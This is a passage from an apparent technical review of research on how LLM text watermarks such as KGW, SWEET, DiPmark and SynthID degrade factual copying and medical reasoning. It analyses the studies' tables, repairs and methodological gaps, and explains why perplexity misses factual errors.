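Ye and colleagues examined the entropy of the factual tokens to find the reason. Many of these tokens were above the SWEET threshold of 0.695, so the watermark still applied to them. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most 0.693 in natural logarithms, so the threshold protects any such choice, including the paper's example of "May 12" against "May 21". It fails when the probability is spread over more options.

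For example, the correct number might have a probability of 70%, with six other numbers at 5% each. The entropy is 1.15, so SWEET marks this token. If γ is 0.5 and half of the other numbers are green, a δ of 2 lowers the correct number's average probability to 58%, and a δ of 3 lowers it to 50%.

Matching SWEET's detection rate to KGW's can make this worse. KGW gets some of its signal from choices between two tokens, which SWEET leaves unmarked. If a short answer contains many such choices, SWEET may need a higher δ on the tokens it does mark, and some of those are facts. But its detector ignores the unmarked tokens, which makes detection easier. Which effect is larger depends on the text, so SWEET's success on code does not guarantee success on copied facts.

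High entropy at a factual token doesn't always make a factual error more likely. The probability may be split between "145–162" and "between 145 and 162", which are both correct. Ye and colleagues report average entropies, which don't distinguish variation in wording from uncertainty about the value.

### Direct changes and drift

Ye and colleagues studied prefix-induced drift, the effect of earlier changes in wording. To do this, they added up the model's attention weights on the tokens in the passage that supported the correct answer. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one.

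Even with the watermark off at factual tokens, that total fell with all six schemes as the earlier text became easier to detect.

A further experiment gave the model a passage and three questions, and varied only whether the target question came first, second or third. With a watermark, the later the model answered the target question, the less attention it gave to the supporting facts. Ye and colleagues call this decline a "watermark avalanche". Position mattered much less without a watermark, so the length of the preceding text cannot explain most of the decline.

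They then measured errors in the same way, using KGW. The loss they could remove by protecting factual tokens was fairly stable across positions. The remaining loss grew with the length of the answer and exceeded the removable loss after about 70 tokens.

For KGW, this is convincing evidence that earlier changes matter, although attention only partly explains why a model chooses a token. The result may also reflect how badly a strong watermark damages the text. At 90% detection, KGW raised the perplexity of the answers from 1.45 to 12.98, which means the typical probability of a token fell from about 69% to 8%. One watermarked answer in the paper begins "Fasting glucrose range" and soon becomes unreadable. A milder watermark on a longer answer might cause less drift.

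The fall in attention is harder to explain for Gumbel-max and other schemes that preserve the model's distribution, because they are guaranteed to preserve the distribution of the earlier wording too.

### Protecting the token and restoring attention

Ye and colleagues propose one repair for direct changes to factual tokens and another for drift. Fact-Preserving Token Intervention, the token repair, works in three steps:

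1. Before the model answers, software finds the names, dates, numbers and other facts in the passage.
2. The program puts their tokens in a protected set.
3. At every step, it leaves the scores of the protected tokens as they were and applies the watermark to all other tokens.

Fact-Preserving Attention Intervention, the attention repair, adds a number λ (lambda) to the raw attention scores of the passage's factual tokens. As with logits, a softmax turns these scores into weights. If the factual tokens had 10% of the attention, a λ of 0.5 would raise their share to about 15%. A formula, fitted on separate data, sets λ according to how strongly the answer is watermarked so far and how far into the answer the model is.

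Both repairs can weaken the watermark, so the researchers readjusted its strength to restore the original detection rate. These are the remaining losses on Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| Watermark | 90%, token repair | 90%, both repairs | 98%, token repair | 98%, both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 1.9 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| KGW | 2.4 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| GumbelSoft | 3.2 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
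| DiPmark | 1.7 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Gumbel-max | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| SynthID-style | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

At 90% detection, the token repair cut KGW's loss from 12.9 points to 2.4, and adding the attention repair cut it to 0.9. Two general methods for reducing false statements reduced the loss less. DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers in the model, left a loss of 9.6 points. DeCoRe compares the model with a version that is worse at retrieving information from the prompt. It left a loss of 3.2 points and slowed the model by about a quarter, while the two repairs together barely slowed it.

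With both repairs, KGW still lost 6.3 points at 98% detection. The text before a fact may be too damaged by the time the model reaches it. In one example, the repaired answer gave the correct range of 145–162 but then stated that the specific value was not listed, although the passage contained the other two readings.

The token repair's success is surprising because the printed formula should often make copying less accurate. It removes the boost from a correct token that happens to be green but keeps the boost on any green token that is not in the passage. For example, if a correct token has a probability of 95% and the rest is spread evenly over tokens that are not in the passage, ordinary KGW with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 lowers the correct token's probability to 89.5% on average. The formula lowers it to 81.9% every time, the same as if the token were always red.

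The formula helps when the competing token is another fact from the passage, since neither token gets a boost. But in the glucose example, the wrong values 160, 200 and 73 are not among the passage's readings. Perhaps the program turned the watermark off completely at factual positions, as in the attention experiment. If so, the results support that stronger rule.

The attention repair also lacks a control. The experiment compares a watermarked model with the repair to an unwatermarked model without it. Pointing a model towards the facts in a passage could improve its answers even without a watermark, and any such improvement would be mistaken for recovery from the watermark's damage. Running the repair on the unwatermarked model would show how much of the gain occurs without a watermark.

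### Losses where theory predicts none

Gumbel-max, DiPmark, the Unbiased watermark, TextSeal, and SynthID with two candidates per match all reduced accuracy in this study, by 2.7 to 6.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B at 90% detection, even though they should leave it unchanged on average.

Ye and colleagues explain that a scheme can preserve the overall distribution and still introduce a factual error into a particular answer. This is true, and ordinary random sampling also makes some answers wrong. But a scheme that preserved the distribution would correct just as many answers, so the explanation doesn't account for twice as many changes in one direction as in the other.

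A systematic cause seems more likely than unlucky keys, because a key should help about as often as it hurts, and here five schemes all lost accuracy, three of them on three models each. The paper doesn't give the number of keys, though, and an unlucky key could produce a loss in one experiment.

The strength setting is one candidate, because neither basic Gumbel-max nor "δ-reweighting", the version of the Unbiased watermark in this study, has anything to tune. (The δ in "δ-reweighting" is unrelated to KGW's.) Wu and colleagues point out that under both rules, the key and the model's probabilities fully determine the token.

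The paper doesn't explain how the researchers varied the strength of these schemes. Watermarking only some of the tokens would keep the guarantee, but the stronger version of Gumbel-max that Gloaguen and colleagues derived would break it, because it makes unlikely tokens more common. Losses from Gumbel-max and the SynthID-style scheme grew roughly ninefold between 50% and 98% detection, whereas a scheme that kept the guarantee would show no average loss at any strength.

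A mismatch in the sampling code is another possible cause. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 95% and one wrong token has the other 5%. At the study's temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9, the unwatermarked model would always choose the correct token. If the watermarking code used the original probabilities instead, it would choose the wrong token 5% of the time, even with perfectly random numbers. The paper gives the same settings for both runs but not the order of operations. The guarantee also fails if the code reuses random numbers within an answer.

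The paper doesn't report a second unwatermarked run, which would have shown how much of the 7.1% and 3.5% is ordinary variation. Such a run should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. It would also have revealed any bias from selecting questions that the model answered correctly the first time, because a rerun of those questions can only do as well or worse.

Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI security software, comes closer to this control. The company tested six models with the distribution-preserving version of SynthID-Text and compared the changes in behaviour with those caused by an ordinary change in temperature. On some models, the watermark changed behaviour more. The effect depended on the model and the key, and changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the overall score. The test covered tool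 calls and refusals, so it doesn't explain the net loss on copied facts.

### Settings that discourage copying

Ye and colleagues used two decoding settings that are odd choices for a test of copying: a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and a ban on repeating any sequence of three tokens. Both also applied to the unwatermarked runs, so they cannot cause a net loss by themselves, but they can make the correct token easier for the watermark to displace.

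The common form of the repetition penalty divides a positive logit by 1.1. If it counts tokens in the prompt, it penalises the facts the model needs to copy. A correct token's logit of 20 would drop to 18.2, and if its rivals were not in the prompt, its probability would fall from 99% to 94%. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, KGW would then lower that probability by an average of about 6 points instead of 1.3, before any adjustment for temperature or top-p.

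The three-token ban would be more damaging if it counted the prompt, because a model that had copied "on May" could not then copy "12". The paper doesn't specify whether the ban did, but one printed answer, from an unwatermarked model, copies the full citation "2023 WL 183472 (9th Cir.)" from the passage. A ban that counted the prompt would have prevented this, so the ban probably applied only to the answer.

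Even then, the ban could interfere with a list of measurements. The sequence "mg/dL;" takes at least three tokens in these models' vocabularies, so the ban should allow it only once per answer. The unwatermarked glucose answer in the paper contains it twice, so either the ban was off for that example or the answer is an illustration and not a real output. Repeating the experiment without the penalty and the ban would show how much they contribute to the losses.

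### A similar test from July

No reply to the study or replication of it seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest comparison is an earlier paper. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Corrupt the Fact*, also asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about Wikipedia passages, 50 from an existing benchmark called WikiEval and 300 from a larger set of their own. They report a "knowledge corruption rate", a measure of how far answers depart from the facts in the source:

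| Watermark | WikiEval | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| KGW | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| SWEET | 22.8% | 17.4% |
| Unbiased | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| DiPmark | 14.5% | 16.1% |

SWEET again did worse than KGW. But the Unbiased watermark and DiPmark did about as badly as KGW, which conflicts with both the theory and the results from Ye and colleagues.

The difference may come from the task. Huang and colleagues designed their own watermark to rewrite a finished answer. If the other watermarked answers were also rewrites while the unwatermarked ones were originals, some of the errors would come from the rewriting. The WikiEval scores for word overlap with the reference suggest this, because they fell from 63 to between 40 and 44 with every existing scheme, including those that preserve the distribution. Testing unwatermarked rewrites would have separated the effect of rewriting from that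 of watermarking. The figures also come from a single run at default strengths, so they are weak evidence of which scheme is best at a given detection rate.

### Watermarks in commercial use

The full title of the October paper attributes the errors to "production watermarking", but its evidence about commercial systems is indirect. Gemini and Claude both use versions of SynthID, while the experiments used a "SynthID-style" scheme on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. That scheme is based on the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Google DeepMind's 2024 paper. The results don't show how often Gemini or Claude miscopies a fact. The study also did not test textGrain, an OpenAI design that *TextSeal2* (2026) cites from a technical report of October 2026.

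The SynthID-style scheme also had the smallest loss of the six, far below those of the green-list schemes KGW and SWEET.

Anthropic states that its watermark is sparser in factual passages. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so there are no alternatives for the watermark to favor. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026), argues more broadly that watermarking and quality are not inherently in conflict. In his view, nearly every output is already one sample from an enormous number of about equally good ones.

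That describes the wording of an answer better than it describes a copied date, because any other date would be wrong. The date is safe if the model is nearly certain of it. Otherwise, its average accuracy depends on how well the watermarking scheme preserves the model's distribution. The study found that many factual tokens have high entropy, which suggests that small models are not always certain, even when the prompt contains the answer. Larger models may be, but the study didn't test them.

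The comparison is also limited because the printed glucose answer has only about 40 tokens. With γ at 0.5, a green-list watermark needs about 31 green tokens out of 40 (77%) to be detected 90% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate. In a 200-token text, it needs only about 125 (63%), so a weaker watermark can reach the same detection rate. Under the European code, providers are expected to watermark free-form text only when it exceeds 200 tokens. Longer answers can also drift more, so testing a weaker watermark on facts stated late in long answers would be more relevant to providers.

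## Medical answers: accuracy scores and audits of the reasoning

A medical answer can name the right disease but give a false reason for it. Two studies have measured how watermarks affect medical answers. Rieff and colleagues ran the larger study and consider the other study's findings unreliable.

### A score weighted towards facts

Hastuti and colleagues published *Factuality Beyond Coherence* in November 2025. They tested KGW, SWEET, DiPmark and EXP-Edit on three tasks:

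- continuing a medical text for 200 words after a 30-word opening
- answering 200 health questions of exactly ten words each
- condensing a patient's long question into a short one

Most experiments used Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 7B with further training on medical text. Some also used BioMistral 7B and MedLlama-3 8B. The watermarks ran at default strengths, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2 for KGW. On the two longer tasks, the detector identified at least 93% of Meditron's watermarked texts and flagged no unwatermarked ones.

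GPT-4o compared the watermarked and unwatermarked versions and rated each from 1 to 5 on three aspects. Coherence is how clear the language is. Relevance is whether the text covers what the prompt asked for. Factual accuracy is whether the text avoids introducing wrong or unrelated medical terms. Hastuti and colleagues combined the three into a "factuality-weighted score":

FWS = 0.4 × (relevance + factual accuracy) + 0.2 × coherence

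On the question-answering task, KGW scored 0.411, DiPmark 0.408, SWEET 0.393 and EXP-Edit 0.369. The paper gives no such score for unwatermarked text, so these figures rank the watermarks but don't show how much each one lowered the score.

Watermarking did lower the separate ratings. Averaged over all tasks and watermarks, relevance fell by 12.4%, coherence by 11.6% and factual accuracy by 11.1%. The paper concludes that watermarking often harms factual accuracy more than coherence, but factual accuracy fell the least in these averages.

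Six people, two of them medical practitioners, rated a sample of answers watermarked with KGW. Their combined scores had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's, but the correlation for factual accuracy alone was 0.61. The weights in the combined score hardly matter, since a version that favoured coherence still had a correlation of 0.81.

Hastuti and colleagues also used software to find diseases that a model mentioned but the human-written reference did not, and counted a disease as hallucinated if its meaning was too far from the reference. Compared with unwatermarked text, the hallucination rate rose by 3.1% with KGW, 3.2% with SWEET, 1.8% with EXP-Edit and 0.6% with DiPmark. This measure is rough because a good answer may mention a condition that the reference left out. But KGW's answers scored slightly higher than unwatermarked ones on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency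 (0.273 against 0.264).

### Three objections to the first study

Rieff and colleagues object that the study used instruction-tuned models without chat templates, stopped every output at 25 tokens and had no paired unwatermarked baseline for measuring hallucinations. The study's own paper only partly supports these objections.

A chat template is the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Hastuti and colleagues gave the models each question "without additional instructions" and mention no template. But they say their main model, Meditron, was made by continued pretraining, not instruction tuning, so it had no chat format to leave out. The objection is more plausible for BioMistral. When Rieff and colleagues tested BioMistral, its median answer to an exam question was about six words long, and they left it out of their main conclusions.

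The 25-token limit conflicts with the paper, which gives a length of about 200 tokens for completions and answers and under 100 for summaries. The paper also reproduces a page of the questionnaire for human raters, where one of the model's answers is more than 100 words long. Rieff and colleagues don't say where they got the 25-token limit.

The paper measures the rise in the hallucination rate against unwatermarked text, and GPT-4o and the human raters saw the watermarked and unwatermarked versions of each answer. But the paper also reports that watermarked texts introduced 3.6 to 4.4 new diseases per 200 tokens, and it gives no matching count for unwatermarked text.

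More seriously, the study doesn't separate the watermark's effect from ordinary random variation. It uses SimCSE to measure how similar in meaning the watermarked answers are to unwatermarked ones. Unwatermarked text scores 1.000 because it is compared with itself, but a second unwatermarked answer to the same question would score lower too. On Meditron's answers, KGW and the distribution-preserving DiPmark both scored 0.628, so most of the drop from 1.000 probably comes from sampling a new answer.

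The ratings have the same problem. On Meditron's answers, factual accuracy fell by 4.8% with KGW and by 8.1% with DiPmark, which in theory should cause no average loss. Noise or a fault in the code could explain DiPmark's drop, and either could also explain KGW's smaller one. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a watermark does, though not for most of the reasons Rieff and colleagues give.

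Hastuti and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply by early December 2026.

### Auditing the explanation as well as the answer

Rieff and colleagues tested 11 text models on MedQA, a set of 2,000 four-option questions from United States medical licensing exams. They tested 7 models that also read images on MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 five-option questions with one to six images each, such as scans and tissue slides. Every model explained its reasoning before choosing a letter. The watermarked and unwatermarked runs used the same prompts, random seeds and temperature (0.7).

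The study compares KGW, DiPmark, Gumbel-max, SynthID and PPL. PPL, a scheme from Gloaguen and colleagues, limits the average rise in surprise. Even a limit of zero doesn't preserve the model's distribution, because the scheme can offset an unlikely token under one set of random scores with a more likely token under another.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judged the explanations in three audits:

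- It read single answers and flagged defects such as invented terms, real terms with the wrong meaning, misspellings, contradictions and details that were not in the patient's case. It knew neither the correct option nor whether the answer had a watermark.
- It compared the watermarked and unwatermarked answers to the same question and decided whether they interpreted the case in incompatible ways.
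- It compared the working of reasoning models with and without a watermark.

A physician checked the judge by rating 500 single answers and 150 pairs without knowing the model or the watermark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the same material. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

| Judgment | Gemini and physician | Gemini and Claude |
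|---|---|---|
| Confident reasoning from a false premise | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Invented terms | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Misspelt terms | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Seriously incompatible interpretations | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Invented details of the case | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Misread clues | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Real terms with the wrong meaning | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The counts of invented terms are therefore more reliable than the counts of misused ones. The physician's sample contained only SynthID and DiPmark text, so the judge's reliability on the other three watermarks is less certain.

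### The right letter for the wrong reasons

On most models, the watermarks barely changed exam accuracy. The audits were less reassuring. These are the results for Phi-4-14B, a general-purpose model from Microsoft, on MedQA. The detection rates are the highest that each watermark reached on this model in a separate test of different strengths:

| Watermark | Detection rate | Accuracy | Invented terms per 100 questions | Misused terms per 100 questions | Correct but flawed answers |
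|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.4% | 0.3 | 4.1 | 11.4% |
| DiPmark | 60% | 80.5% | 0.4 | 6.7 | 15.0% |
| Gumbel-max, stronger version | 98% | 78.9% | 2.1 | 8.1 | 17.9% |
| KGW | 99% | 80.7% | 1.8 | 7.7 | 20.9% |
| PPL | 100% | 72.8% | 4.1 | 8.4 | 21.0% |
| SynthID, larger tournament | 99% | 78.2% | 6.9 | 12.1 | 26.3% |

With SynthID, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, but the share of correct answers with at least one flaw in the reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. A rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even if the audit covered only a few hundred questions.

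The last column appears to show flawed answers as a percentage of all answers, including wrong ones. If it were a percentage of correct answers only, it could not be lower than the percentage of correct answers with a confident error (12.3% without a watermark), because a confident error is just one type of flaw. If the column does cover all answers, about 14% of Phi's correct answers had a flaw without a watermark and about 34% had one with SynthID.

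Some of the errors would be hard for a layperson to notice. One watermarked answer recommended "Naftifloxacin", an antibiotic that does not exist. Another mentioned "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels. A third wrongly stated that benzodiazepines keep certain channels in nerve cells open for longer, which is how barbiturates work. Benzodiazepines make the channels open more often.

A multiple-choice score misses such errors because it depends only on which of the four options the model picks. The model can misname a drug in its explanation and still choose the right option if the patient's symptoms point clearly to it. The error can still mislead a doctor who reads the explanation or harm a patient who acts on it.

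The type of error depended on the watermark. PPL mostly caused misspellings, adding about 70 per 100 questions on Phi and 89 on Llama-3.1-70B. SynthID and KGW produced more invented and misused terms. Lingshu-7B, a medical model that reads images, went from 1.5 invented terms per 100 questions to about 41 with SynthID.

Rieff and colleagues found that DiPmark did the least damage, but the comparison isn't fair. They say the audits used the weakest setting that reaches 99% detection, but they ran DiPmark at only one setting, and on MedQA the detector caught between 25% and 90% of the DiPmark-watermarked answers, depending on the model. KGW would also have done less damage at a weaker setting.

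Even so, DiPmark raised the rate of correct but flawed answers on Phi by 3.6 points, which the paper reports as statistically significant. The rate also rose on the other six text models, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. On the image models, the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. The paper suggests that a fixed key could explain the result on Phi. A single key could also affect several of the models in the same way, because some of them derive from Llama and share its vocabulary. Ruling this out would require tests with more keys.

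### Disagreement and ordinary resampling

In the paper's comparison of paired answers, up to about 40% of the pairs in which both versions chose the correct option contained incompatible interpretations of the case.

The judge's instructions illustrate this with the case of a boy whose red blood cells break down after he takes an antibiotic. The correct option is an enzyme deficiency. One answer explains the deficiency and selects it. The other attributes the breakdown to a cell membrane defect but still selects the enzyme deficiency.

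But two unwatermarked answers could also disagree like this. Using the same seed doesn't prevent it, because the two texts can diverge once a single token differs. Rieff and colleagues report no comparison between two unwatermarked runs, so the 40% has no baseline.

DiPmark offers a rough substitute, since its answers should resemble fresh samples from the unwatermarked model:

| Model | DiPmark | Gumbel-max | KGW | PPL | SynthID |
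|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 10.8% | 11.3% | 14.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 35.0% | 38.3% | 31.7% | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 22.6% | 33.0% | 42.9% | 20.0% | 30.5% |

On MedGemma-4B, KGW and PPL caused no more disagreement than DiPmark, which suggests that this small model often changes its interpretation from one sample to the next. On Phi, SynthID caused less than 5 points more disagreement than DiPmark. The only large difference was on Lingshu-7B, where KGW exceeded DiPmark by about 20 points. The watermark probably contributes to the disagreements on some models, but it doesn't cause 40% of paired answers to conflict.

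The figures for Phi are also uncertain because its disagreement rate with SynthID is 3.3% in a summary table but 15.4% in the full results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The resampling problem doesn't apply to the rise in flawed answers on Phi, because the judge rated each answer separately and a second unwatermarked run should contain about as many flaws as the first.

### How the harm grows with strength

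Rieff and colleagues also measured MedQA accuracy at a range of strengths. KGW affected two models with 70 billion parameters very differently:

| δ | Llama-3.1-70B, detected | Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy | OpenBioLLM-70B, detected | OpenBioLLM-70B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.0% | – | 73.8% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 90.1% | 3% | 74.6% |
| 1 | 22% | 90.0% | 11% | 74.9% |
| 2 | 71% | 89.6% | 51% | 73.4% |
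| 3 | 95% | 90.0% | 86% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 99% | 90.4% | 96% | 63.2% |
| 5 | – | – | 99% | 54.9% |

With 2,000 questions, chance could produce a difference of about 2 points for the Llama model and 3 for OpenBioLLM, a model trained for medical use. Llama's accuracy stayed near 90% throughout. OpenBioLLM's accuracy showed no loss larger than chance could explain up to a δ of 2, but had fallen 19 points by a δ of 5.

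Part of the difference arose because OpenBioLLM's answers were harder to mark, so reaching 99% detection required a higher δ. But even at the same δ of 4, OpenBioLLM lost 10.6 points, while Llama lost 0.6.

Medical training alone does not explain the fragility. UltraMedical-70B, another medical model of the same size, lost only 1.4 points when KGW reached 99% detection, although PPL and SynthID damaged it badly. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no medical specialisation, lost 8.3 points with KGW at δ = 2.

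Phi's reasoning became more flawed before its accuracy changed much. Without a watermark, about 12% of its correct answers contained a confident error. With KGW, that share rose gradually, from 14.2% when the detector caught 6% of answers to 21.6% when it caught almost all of them. With SynthID, the share stayed near 13.7% until the detector caught 84% of answers, then rose to 19.1% at 97% detection and 25.0% at 99%.

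The detection rates correspond to tournament sizes in the accuracy tests. The two flat points used two and three candidates per match, and the two high ones used four and five. SynthID's sharp decline therefore happened well above two candidates. The two-candidate version preserves the distribution and, according to Rieff and colleagues, is the typical choice in the original design.

The two-candidate version of SynthID did no measurable harm to accuracy. Across the six ordinary text models in the strength tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1, with an average gain of 0.2. But the detector caught only 23% to 91% of the answers, and 48% of Phi's. The harm attributed to SynthID comes from enlarging the tournament to raise detection to 99% in individual medical answers. A provider could instead keep two candidates, but would then miss many answers.

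Rieff and colleagues say earlier work considered 99% necessary for regulation. If regulators accept a lower level, a provider could stay below the point where SynthID's harm rises sharply. KGW has no such point, and every increase in δ improves detection but reduces quality somewhat.

Perplexity rose with watermark strength on every model, but the size of the rise did not predict these losses in accuracy. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy held steady under KGW despite a clear rise in perplexity, while UltraMedical-70B's accuracy collapsed under PPL with only a moderate rise.

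### Accuracy figures that do not match

The paper reports accuracy both in the strength tests and alongside the audits. The audits supposedly used the weakest settings that reached 99% detection, so the losses should be similar. Some differ by far more than noise could explain. Here are the losses in percentage points, taking the setting in the strength tests that reached 99% or, for OpenBioLLM, came closest to it:

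| Model and watermark | Strength tests | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynthID | 24.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KGW | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| UltraMedical-70B, SynthID | 23.5 | 9.2 |
| UltraMedical-70B, PPL | 16.6 | 39.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B, KGW | 18.9 | 17.4 |
| Phi-4-14B, SynthID | 2.2 | 3.2 |

For UltraMedical with PPL, the discussion of perplexity gives yet another figure, 31 points.

The audit may have used different settings or only some of the questions. For Llama-3.1-8B with SynthID, its results would be consistent with a weaker setting. The two-candidate version lost 1.1 points in the strength tests, close to the audit's 2.0, and the audit found few extra misspellings or invented terms. If the audit used that version, it understates the harm from a watermark strong enough for 99% detection, because the detector caught only 86% of answers with two candidates.

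The main results for Phi with SynthID and OpenBioLLM with KGW are safer to rely on, because in each case the two accuracy losses are close to each other. The detailed audit results for Llama-3.1-8B and UltraMedical are much harder to interpret until someone reproduces them with known settings.

### What the models reported seeing

On the image questions, accuracy again stayed close to the unwatermarked scores, but some models had scored only slightly above chance to begin with. MedGemma-4B scored 24.4% without a watermark and 20.1% at SynthID's strongest listed setting. Guessing among five options gives 20%, so the loss of 4.3 points removed almost all of the model's advantage over guessing.

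The judge also counted how many statements about each image were correct and how many contradicted the image. Without a watermark, Lingshu-7B averaged 1.15 correct statements per question and 0.77 that contradicted the image. With KGW, the contradictions outnumbered the correct statements, 1.14 to 1.03. Gemma-4-31B, a larger general-purpose model, averaged 2.55 correct statements and 0.53 contradictions, and none of the watermarks changed either average by more than 0.04.

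A clinician then rated each of these two models' answers to five image questions as acceptable, borderline or unacceptable. The harm rate counts an unacceptable answer as 1 and a borderline one as a half. Lingshu-7B's harm rate was about 0.27 without a watermark and between 0.5 and 0.8 with its strongest watermarks. Gemma's was about 0.12 without a watermark and stayed close to that with every scheme except PPL, which raised it to about 0.40.

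This panel did include ordinary resampling, with 50 unwatermarked answers to each question. But Rieff and colleagues compare each watermarked result, which is based on five answers, with a margin of error calculated from 250. For a group of five with a true harm rate of 0.27, the standard deviation could be as large as 0.2, so a rate of 0.5 could easily be due to chance, though 0.8 probably isn't. The paper describes the panel as a qualitative check.

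### A wrong turn early in the answer

Rieff and colleagues suspect that many failures begin where the model chooses between two interpretations of the same evidence. One changed token could commit the model to the wrong interpretation, and the rest of the explanation would follow from it. Ye and colleagues found a similar drift in copied facts, but here the early change is in the diagnosis itself.

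To test the idea, they wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves and applied the watermark from the next token on. They ran 200 trials per setting on three image questions with Qwen-3-VL-32B, varying the watermark key.

One question concerns a child with kidney inflammation after a streptococcal infection. The misleading opening describes damage typical of another kidney disease. Without a watermark, this opening lowered accuracy only from 64.0% to 60.7%, because the model usually corrected itself using the child's history. With PPL added, accuracy fell to 43.5%.

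On another question, a helpful opening raised accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3%, and KGW with a δ of 3 lowered it to 38.0%. On the third question, which also had a misleading opening, KGW lowered accuracy from 30.7% to 14.5% with a δ of 1 and to 6.1% with a δ of 3.

The experiment shows that a watermark can greatly lower accuracy on particular questions. An unlucky key is unlikely to be the cause, because the experiment used varied keys. The paper reports no watermarked answers without a prepared opening, so the experiment does not establish that the openings made the watermark more harmful on these three questions.

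The questions are also unrepresentative, because Rieff and colleagues selected them for the purpose. Over the full set of image questions, the same model scored 38.9% without a watermark and 38.5% with KGW at a δ of 3. Large losses on a few questions can disappear in an average when accuracy on the others improves or stays the same.

### Marking the answer but not the reasoning

Rieff and colleagues also tested answer-only marking, the approach behind ReasonMark, on MedQA with ordinary KGW. The table shows accuracy with a δ of 5, with detection rates in brackets, and how much longer the whole output became when the watermark covered the reasoning too:

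| Model | No watermark | Answer only | Whole output | Added length, whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.2% | 58.9% (97%) | 57.2% (99%) | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.6% | 81.5% (98%) | 82.1% (100%) | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 92.3% | 90.8% (92%) | 89.8% (100%) | 45% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 94.6% | 94.1% (99%) | 77.1% (100%) | 36% |

At a very high watermark strength, Qwen-3.5-27B lost 17.5 points of accuracy when KGW marked its whole output, but only 0.5 when KGW marked the answer alone. The other three models had similar accuracy either way. With δ lowered to 3, no model lost more than 0.9 points when KGW marked the whole output.

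Watermarking the reasoning had a clearer effect on how the models worked. Their terminology became less precise, and they returned to points they had already settled. In one excerpt, the unwatermarked reasoning covers a patient's low vitamin D and normal calcium in a single sentence. The reasoning watermarked at a δ of 3 includes repeated plans to check the calcium again. At a δ of 1, the outputs were at most 5% longer than without a watermark.

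The extra length may help explain what happened to Qwen-3.5-27B. Reasoning models had a limit of 10,000 tokens, and a model that keeps rechecking its work could reach that limit before answering. The paper doesn't report how many questions went unanswered.

A gap like this would explain a contradiction in the results. Under the judge's instructions, a wrong answer counts as a risk of harm. Qwen-3.5-27B got 22.9% of its answers wrong, so at least 22.9% should have been rated a risk of harm, but the reported rate is 2.6%. The paper also describes the change in diagnostic accuracy as negligible for all four models. The audit must have left out many of the wrong answers or used a different set of outputs.

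Rieff and colleagues say that watermarking only the answer does essentially no harm. That should be true by design for the reasoning, which is not watermarked. At a δ of 5, accuracy fell on all four models, by an average of 1.1 points, though each model's loss is within the noise.

Answer-only marking made the watermark harder to detect in the final answers. With a δ of 3, the detector flagged 59% of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, compared with 82% when the watermark also covered the reasoning. Raising δ to 5 increased the answer-only rate to 92%, still below the 99% target.

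## Perplexity, model judges and user ratings

Many studies that find little or no harm from watermarking measured fluency or satisfaction, because checking facts is slow and expensive. They calculated perplexity, had another language model compare answers, or asked people which version they preferred. These results can show that readers are unlikely to notice a watermark, but they are much weaker evidence that a date or dosage is right. In the medical audits, some watermarked answers gave the correct diagnosis but named a drug that does not exist.

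### Why perplexity misses a wrong date

For a text of T tokens, the definition of perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that a scoring model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 5 means the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a series of choices among five equally likely tokens.

In the earlier example, the model gives "May 12", the correct date, a probability of 55% and "May 21" 45%. In a 25-token sentence with a perplexity of 5, writing the wrong date raises perplexity only to 5.04. Replacing "said" (probability 40%) with "remarked" (1%) is harmless, but it raises perplexity to 5.80, an increase about 20 times as large.

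Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a wrong date barely raises it even when the scoring model gives the right date a much higher probability. If the right date had a probability of 95% and the wrong one 5%, the error would raise the perplexity of a 200-token answer only from 5.00 to 5.07. A scoring model without access to the source document may assign both dates the same probability, and then perplexity does not change at all.

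Repetitive text also gets good perplexity scores. Once a model has written the same sentence several times, it assigns a probability close to 1 to each word in the next copy, so the perplexity of the text falls towards 1. For this reason, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) rejected perplexity as a quality measure in *Mark My Words*.

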